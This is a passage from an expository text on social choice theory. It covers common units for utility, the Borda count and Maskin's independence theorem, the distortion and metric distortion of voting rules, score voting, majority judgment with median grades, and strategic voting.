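Some sums that economists use also fail the test. *Money-metric utility* is the amount of money that would make a household as well off as it is now at some fixed reference prices. In one example, three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2 and spend 20, 50 and 80 per cent of their income on the first of two goods. A government can raise the same revenue by taxing either good. Adding money-metric utilities gives a loss of 1.55 from taxing the first good and 1.31 from taxing the second, which favours taxing the second. But these utilities have no common unit, even though they all use the same reference prices. Their logarithms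 do have a common unit, in which the same percentage increase in consumption counts equally for every household. Adding the logarithms gives a loss of 0.65 from taxing the first good and 0.88 from taxing the second, which favours taxing the first.

There may be more than one common unit for measuring people's gains, and the choice of unit can change which option ranks higher. In an example adapted from Peitler and Schlag, person 1 values a loaf of bread as much as 3 apples, and person 2 values an apple as much as 2 loaves. We can give either a loaf to person 1 or two apples to person 2. The gains are 3 and 2 when measured in apples, so giving the loaf is better, but they are 1 and 4 when measured in loaves, so giving the apples is better. Peitler and Schlag use this to criticize total consumer surplus, whose ranking can depend on which good serves as money.

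Caradonna and Raines show that three familiar rules for lotteries differ in the same way. Suppose a town may receive nothing, £50,000 or £100,000. Its two residents both want the town to get as much as possible, but they differ in their attitudes to risk. Person 1's utilities for the three amounts are 0, 0.8 and 1, and person 2's are 0, 0.3 and 1. The town can choose between £50,000 for certain and an even chance of £100,000 or nothing.

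| What one unit adds | £50,000 for certain | Even chance of £100,000 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability moved from nothing to £100,000 | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Relative utilitarianism |
| Probability moved from nothing to £50,000 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.63 + 1.67 = 2.3 | Harsanyi's sum with unequal weights |
| The same percentage increase in the chance of each grant | log 0.8 + log 0.3 = log 0.24 | log 0.5 + log 0.5 = log 0.25 | Nash's product |

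When both people's utilities run from 0 to 1, moving probability from the worst prize to the best raises them at the same rate. Adding these utilities is relative utilitarianism, and the certain grant wins. Moving probability from nothing to £50,000 raises person 1's utility more, so the group has to divide person 1's utilities by 0.8 and person 2's by 0.3 to equalize the gains. Adding the results gives one of Harsanyi's weighted sums, and the gamble wins. More generally, any shift in probabilities that everyone prefers gives a set of Harsanyi weights, which is why his theorem can't determine them.

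Nash's rule comes from a transfer that multiplies the chance of each grant by the same factor and reduces the chance of getting nothing. This multiplies both people's expected utilities by that factor, so it adds the same amount to their logarithms. The gamble wins narrowly. (The theory strictly covers only lotteries in which every prize has some chance, but giving each missing prize a chance of one in a million would not change any of these results.)

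When a group's preferences over lotteries are varied enough, every common unit is one of these shifts in probability, a proportional increase of the kind behind Nash's rule, or a mixture of the two. This partly answers Weymark's objection that the choice of expected utilities is arbitrary, because in such a group expected utilities can have a common unit but their squares cannot.

Caradonna and Raines describe a common unit as a condition for treating utilities consistently. They don't claim that their utilities measure what people feel, and the theory doesn't show that a unit is worth the same to everyone. Relative utilitarians in the town must still believe that moving from no grant to £100,000 matters equally to both residents, even if one has savings and the other is about to lose their home.

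## Averaging ranks and reported scores

Election organisers can't find out how much each voter has at stake. They have only what voters write on their ballots, usually a ranking and sometimes a set of scores. To average rankings, they have to decide how far apart the places are. If they average scores, voters have a reason to exaggerate.

### The Borda count

The *Borda count* averages the places that people give each alternative. With m alternatives, each ballot gives m points to the one in first place, m − 1 to the next, and so on down to 1. The method is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who wrote about it in 1781, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to the 13th-century writer Ramon Lull.

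The Borda count ranks the alternatives as if everyone's utilities ran from 0 to 1 in equal steps. Person 1's utilities are (1, 0.6, 0) in Profile 1 and (1, 0.9, 0) in Profile 2, and both become (1, 0.5, 0). In both profiles each alternative comes first once, second once and last once, so A, B and C tie with 6 points each.

The encyclopedia gives an example with four candidates in which the method fails ordinal independence.

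| | Honest rankings | Voter 1 moves B to last place |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A, B, C, D | A, C, D, B |
| Voter 2 | B, A, C, D | B, A, C, D |
| Voter 3 | B, A, C, D | B, A, C, D |
| Points for A | 10 | 10 |
| Points for B | 11 | 9 |

Every voter ranks A against B the same way in both columns, but the winner changes from B to A. Voter 1 prefers A and so gains by lying. If voters 2 and 3 respond by moving A to last place, A drops to 6 points and B ties with C at 9, although all three voters actually prefer both A and B to C. Borda reportedly replied to such complaints that his scheme was intended for honest people. Lull recommended that voters first take an oath to tell the truth and rid themselves of all sins.

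### Counting the candidates in between

Ordinal independence requires the group to decide each pair of alternatives separately. In *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems*, Saari argues that this discards the fact that each voter's preferences are transitive. In Profile 1's majority cycle, each pairwise winner gets two votes to one. The totals would be the same if two voters each had the cyclic preferences A over B, B over C and C over A, and the third had the reverse. For those voters, a cycle would be the fair result. Majority voting on pairs uses only the totals, so it must produce the same cycle for Profile 1.

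Saari proposes a weaker condition. The group's ranking of x and y may depend only on how each voter ranks them and how many alternatives each voter places between them. The Borda count meets this condition because a voter who places k alternatives between x and y always gives the higher one k + 1 more points.

Saari finds that, among methods that assign fixed points to places, only the Borda count meets the condition together with anonymity and weak Pareto. An example with three alternatives shows why the points must be evenly spaced. If one voter ranks the alternatives x, y, z and another ranks them y, x, z, then x and y tie. Suppose the second voter changes to z, y, x. Both voters still place x and y next to each other and in the same order as before, so the tie must remain. It remains only if the step from first to second place is worth as much as the step from second to third.

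The economist Eric Maskin defends the same condition by asking what ordinal independence is for. According to Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, its main purpose is to prevent spoilers, as in this example based loosely on the Republican primaries of 2016:

| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio, Kasich, Trump |
| 35% | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |

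Under plurality voting, which counts only first places, Trump wins with 40 per cent, although 60 per cent prefer Kasich to Trump. If Rubio's supporters moved him to last place, Kasich would win with 60 per cent. Nobody ranks Rubio between Kasich and Trump before or after this change, so even the weaker condition requires their order to stay the same. Plurality voting therefore violates it, and Maskin shows that runoff voting does too.

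The weaker condition still lets the group respond to signs of how strongly people feel. In Maskin's second example, 55 per cent of voters always rank y first, x second and z third.

| Ranking of the other 45% | x | y | z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, z, y | 245 | 210 | 145 | x |
| x, y, z | 245 | 255 | 100 | y |

The table gives the Borda points per 100 voters. In the first line, the minority puts z between x and y, which suggests a larger gap in utility between x and y. Suppose we know only that a voter's utilities for the three alternatives are 1, 0.6 and 0, and every assignment is equally likely. If z is in the middle, the gap between x and y is 1. The gap is 0.4 if z is last and 0.6 if z is first. Maskin proves that the expected gap is larger when z is in the middle, whatever the possible utilities, as long as we have no advance information that distinguishes the alternatives.

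With three alternatives, this reasoning even supports the Borda count's equal steps, because the average gap between neighbours is always half the gap between top and bottom. For example, gaps of 0.4 and 0.6 average 0.5, which is half of 1. With four alternatives, the reasoning can fail. If the utilities are 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the average gap is 0.33 between neighbours, 0.9 with one alternative in between and 1 with two. The Borda count makes these gaps proportional to 1, 2 and 3.

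The first line of the table also shows a drawback. Most voters put y first, yet x wins. If z withdrew, y would beat x by 55 to 45. z isn't a spoiler by Maskin's definition, because nobody ranks z first, but y's supporters could fairly say that y lost because of z. The minority might also have placed z in the middle just to defeat y.

### Why only the Borda count remains

Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that meets the weaker independence condition together with unrestricted domain, anonymity, neutrality, continuity and two further conditions:

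- *Positive responsiveness*: moving x up relative to y on some ballots never hurts x against y, and it breaks a tie between them in favour of x.
- *Ranking consistency*: if several separate groups of voters each arrive at the same strict ranking, its top alternative must also win when the groups vote together.

The three rankings behind Profile 1 illustrate the main idea. Suppose a large population holds only these rankings.

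1. If a third of the people hold each ranking, anonymity and neutrality require a three-way tie. Otherwise, renaming the alternatives would produce a cycle.
2. The rankings A, B, C and C, A, B both place A directly above B, while B, C, A places B two places above A. By the weaker independence condition, only the combined share of the first two rankings matters for A against B.
3. A and B tie when this share is two thirds. By positive responsiveness, A is ahead when it is larger and behind when it is smaller.

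The Borda count gives this result, because two voters who each give A one extra point balance one voter who gives B two extra points. For other combinations of rankings, Maskin divides the population into symmetrical parts and combines them using ranking consistency and continuity.

The theorem fails without ranking consistency. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for three candidates that meet the weaker independence condition, anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness but are far from the Borda count. Maskin's proof also assumes a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the theorem to finite populations by requiring that a small change in voters' preferences not affect the outcome too much.

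### How much utility a ranking can lose

Equal steps between ranks may be far from people's actual utilities. Computer scientists measure how bad the consequences can be by dividing the highest total utility that any alternative offers by the total utility of the chosen one. The *distortion* of a rule is the largest value this ratio can take. With two alternatives, the Borda count is the same as majority voting.

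| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 51 people, each | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 49 people, each | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 26.01 | 73.99 |

The majority picks A, so the ratio is about 2.84. When there are two alternatives and each person's utilities add up to 1, the ratio can't exceed 3. At least half of the people give the majority's choice a utility of at least 0.5, so that choice gets at least a quarter of the total utility and the other alternative gets at most three quarters.

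With more alternatives, the loss can be much greater. Suppose 90 voters choose among ten candidates. Nine candidates are each the favourite of ten voters, and every voter ranks the tenth candidate second. The Borda count elects the tenth candidate. But if each voter gets a utility of 1 from their favourite and 0 from anyone else, the tenth candidate has a total utility of 0 and each of the others has 10, so the ratio is infinite.

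Electing one of the other nine can also produce much less total utility than electing the tenth candidate. The winner's ten supporters may value every candidate at 0.1, while the other 80 voters divide their utility equally between their own favourite and the tenth candidate. The winner then has a total of 1, and the tenth candidate has 41.

Plurality voting keeps the ratio finite. With N voters and m candidates, the winner is the favourite of at least 1/m of the voters, and each of these voters gives the winner at least 1/m. The winner's total is then at least N/m², and no candidate's total can exceed N, so the ratio is at most m². *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) reports that no rule without randomness has a distortion that grows more slowly than m².

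Rules that use lotteries can have much lower distortion. With m candidates, the Stable Lottery Rule in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* has a distortion of order √m, which is the best possible. For 100 candidates, √m is 10 and m² is 10,000, though the bounds also include constant factors. If utilities run from 0 to 1, every rule under which nobody can gain by misreporting has a higher distortion, of at least order m^(2/3).

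### Measuring the loss in distances

The bounds are much lower if voters and candidates are points in some unknown space and voters prefer closer candidates. A voter's loss is their distance from the winner. Someone who prefers a to b must be at least half as far from b as a is. So even if b would have been the better choice, a's supporters would still have had a substantial loss under b, which limits how much worse a can be.

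Suppose two candidates, a and b, are 2 apart. One voter is halfway between them and ranks a first, and the other is at b. The voters' total distance from the winner is 3 if a wins and 1 if b wins. If the first voter is instead at a and the second is halfway and ranks b first, the rankings are the same but the totals are reversed. So no rule that uses only rankings and no randomness can guarantee a total less than 3 times the smallest possible. Tossing a coin gives an expected total of 2 in either case.

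Some voting rules, such as Plurality Veto, guarantee a ratio of 3 however many candidates there are. Plurality Veto starts by giving each candidate one point for every first-place vote. The voters then take turns removing a point from the candidate they like least among those who still have points, and the last candidate with points wins.

Researchers have almost found the lowest metric distortion that a lottery rule can guarantee. In 2024 Moses Charikar and colleagues reduced the upper bound from 3 to 2.753. Two papers then lowered it to 2.5, and *Draw, Then Draw* (2026) lowered it to 2.1441. The latest rule, from *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026), guarantees 2.1248. No lottery rule can guarantee less than 2.1126.

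Their rule builds on an imaginary game in which one player draws a few candidates from a lottery, an opponent names one candidate, and a random voter picks a favourite from all of them. The group elects a candidate drawn from the first player's best lottery. With two draws this guarantees 7/3, and the new rule improves on this by changing how much the draws count.

Such a lottery may give many candidates some chance of winning. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, prove that every election has a lottery between only two candidates with a distortion below 3. The guaranteed improvement is extremely small, but if half the voters share a favourite, a two-candidate lottery achieves a distortion of 7/3. No rule restricted to two candidates can guarantee a distortion below 7/3 in every election.

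These guarantees cover the worst case, so they don't show which rule does best in a typical election. They also assume that we can add distances across voters. Cai and colleagues, who don't take the space literally, argue that a rule that does reasonably well in every possible space is unlikely to behave unreasonably. That is a good argument for someone who already accepts a common unit of distance, but it doesn't provide one.

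### Asking for scores

A group can avoid distortion by asking people for numbers. In *score voting*, also called range voting, everyone scores each alternative on a fixed scale, and the alternative with the highest mean score wins. If the 100 people in the earlier example report their utilities honestly, B wins, although 51 of them prefer A. Anyone who thinks the numbers are comparable between people can defend this result, because each member of the majority loses only 0.02 and each member of the minority gains 1.

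But the majority doesn't have to accept it. If its 51 members report 1 for A and 0 for B, A wins by 51 to 49. Maskin cites this kind of incentive as a reason not to rely on numerical reports. Score voting rewards exaggeration even when there are only two alternatives, whereas nobody can gain by lying in a majority vote between them. The scores are also hard to check. We can test whether somebody prefers x to y by offering a choice between them, but no similar test shows how strong the preference is. Lotteries provide numbers, but Maskin objects that these measure attitudes to risk, which may be irrelevant when the alternatives are candidates.

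Profile 1 shows how a single person can benefit. Person 2's honest scores are (0, 1, 0.3), and A wins with a mean of 0.60. Person 2 likes A least, so suppose he or she raises C to 1:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Person 2, reported | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Person 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Median | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |

Now C wins, and person 2 prefers C to A. Person 1, who likes C least, could respond by raising B's score from 0.6 to 1, which would tie B with C. Persons 1 and 2 would then be using only 0s and 1s, so their scores would no longer show how strongly they felt.

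A mean is also sensitive to a single extreme score. Suppose nine people give x 0.6 and y 0.5, and a tenth honestly gives x 0.4 and y 0.5. The means are 0.58 and 0.50, so x wins. If the tenth person instead reports 0 for x and 1 for y, the means become 0.54 and 0.55, and y wins even though the other nine prefer x. On a scale from 0 to 1, one of N people can change a mean by at most 1/N. Without a fixed scale, one person could always decide the result by reporting a large enough number.

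### What the median protects

The median is much less sensitive to extreme scores. In the last example, the medians are 0.6 for x and 0.5 for y whatever the tenth person reports. In 2007 the mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki showed how a group could use median grades to escape Arrow's impossibility, and developed the idea into a voting method called *majority judgment*. Voters give each candidate a grade such as "excellent", "good" or "poor", and the candidate with the highest median wins. With an even number of grades, the median is the lower of the middle two. If two candidates have the same median, the group removes one median grade from each and compares the medians of the rest, repeating this until the medians differ.

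Under the median, person 2 in Profile 1 can still change the winner by misreporting a score. With honest scores, the medians are 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C, so A wins. When person 2 raises C to 1, C's median rises to 1 and C wins, as it does under the mean.

The median fully protects against misreporting only when people care about the grades themselves. Suppose person 2 wants C's final grade to be as close as possible to 0.3, whoever wins. Under the median, an honest score is always the best way to achieve this. If someone's honest score is above the median, raising it changes nothing, and lowering it can only move the median further away. The same holds in reverse for someone below the median. Under the mean, person 2 would do better to report 0 for C, which would lower the mean from 0.43 to 0.33.

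When voters care about who wins, the median offers only partial protection against strategic scoring. Suppose a voter honestly scores x above y, but y has the higher median. The voter can raise x's median only if their honest score for x is at or below it, and can lower y's median only if their honest score for y is at or above it. The voter may be able to do one of these but not both, because doing both would require an honest score for y above the one for x. In Profile 1, person 2 can raise the median for C but can't lower the median for A.

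This protection has a price, because the median ignores most of the differences between scores. Suppose 101 people score two alternatives:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people, each | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 person | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 50 people, each | 0.1 | 0 |
| Median | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The median favours y, although 100 of the 101 people prefer x. The mean can also overrule a majority, but only when the minority's preferences are stronger in total. Here the one person who prefers y prefers it no more strongly than the others prefer x.

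### Whether grades mean the same to everyone

In a 2012 interview, Arrow conceded that his theorem doesn't cover grades and described voters who sort candidates into three or four classes, such as "very good" and "bad". "This changes the nature of voting," he said, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Grading changes what voters can report, but the group also has to know what the grades mean.

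Balinski and Laraki say that voters must share a "common language" of grades. The philosopher Michael Morreau objected in 2016 that people may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade. Suppose three people grade x and y, and the third is either lenient or strict:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Excellent | Good |
| Person 2 | Poor | Good |
| Person 3, if lenient | Excellent | Good |
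| Person 3, if strict | Fair | Poor |

If person 3 is lenient, the medians are "excellent" for x and "good" for y, so x wins. If person 3 is strict, the medians are "fair" for x and "good" for y, so y wins. Yet person 3 may think the same of x and y in both cases. Morreau showed that if thresholds can differ without limit, the impossibility returns. I think the objection is decisive only in that extreme case. People who share a language and a school system probably agree roughly on what "good" means, though their remaining differences could still decide a close election.

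### When insincere votes help

Insincere voting doesn't always lead to a worse result. In the example with Trump, Kasich and Rubio, if Rubio's supporters voted for Kasich under plurality voting, Kasich would beat Trump by 60 to 40. Kasich also has the highest total utility if everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1 in equal steps.

In *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, Lehtinen (2015) argues that this is typical. In his models, the common voting rules elect the candidate with the highest total utility more often when people vote strategically than when they vote sincerely. Candidates with broad support attract strategic votes more easily than those with passionate supporters and many enemies, so strategic voting lets people express how strongly they feel even when the ballot doesn't record it. Lehtinen accepts that score voting would always elect the candidate with the highest total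 if everyone reported their utilities honestly, but notes that few social choice theorists trust it to do so in practice, because it is easy to manipulate.

Lehtinen also thinks strategic voting undermines the usual way of comparing voting rules. A rule that meets some condition when everyone votes sincerely may violate it when people vote based on how they expect others to vote. He therefore recommends comparing rules by how often they elect the candidate with the highest total utility. A researcher should test all the rules with the same utilities, so that no comparison between people's utilities favours one rule over another.

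This makes the comparison between the rules fair, but it doesn't show that the researcher has identified the best candidate. Doubling person 2's utilities in Profile 1 gives B the highest total instead of A, and a rule that elected A would count as failing. The results also depend on the models' assumptions about what voters know about one another. Lehtinen leaves it to empirical research to determine how often real voters act strategically.
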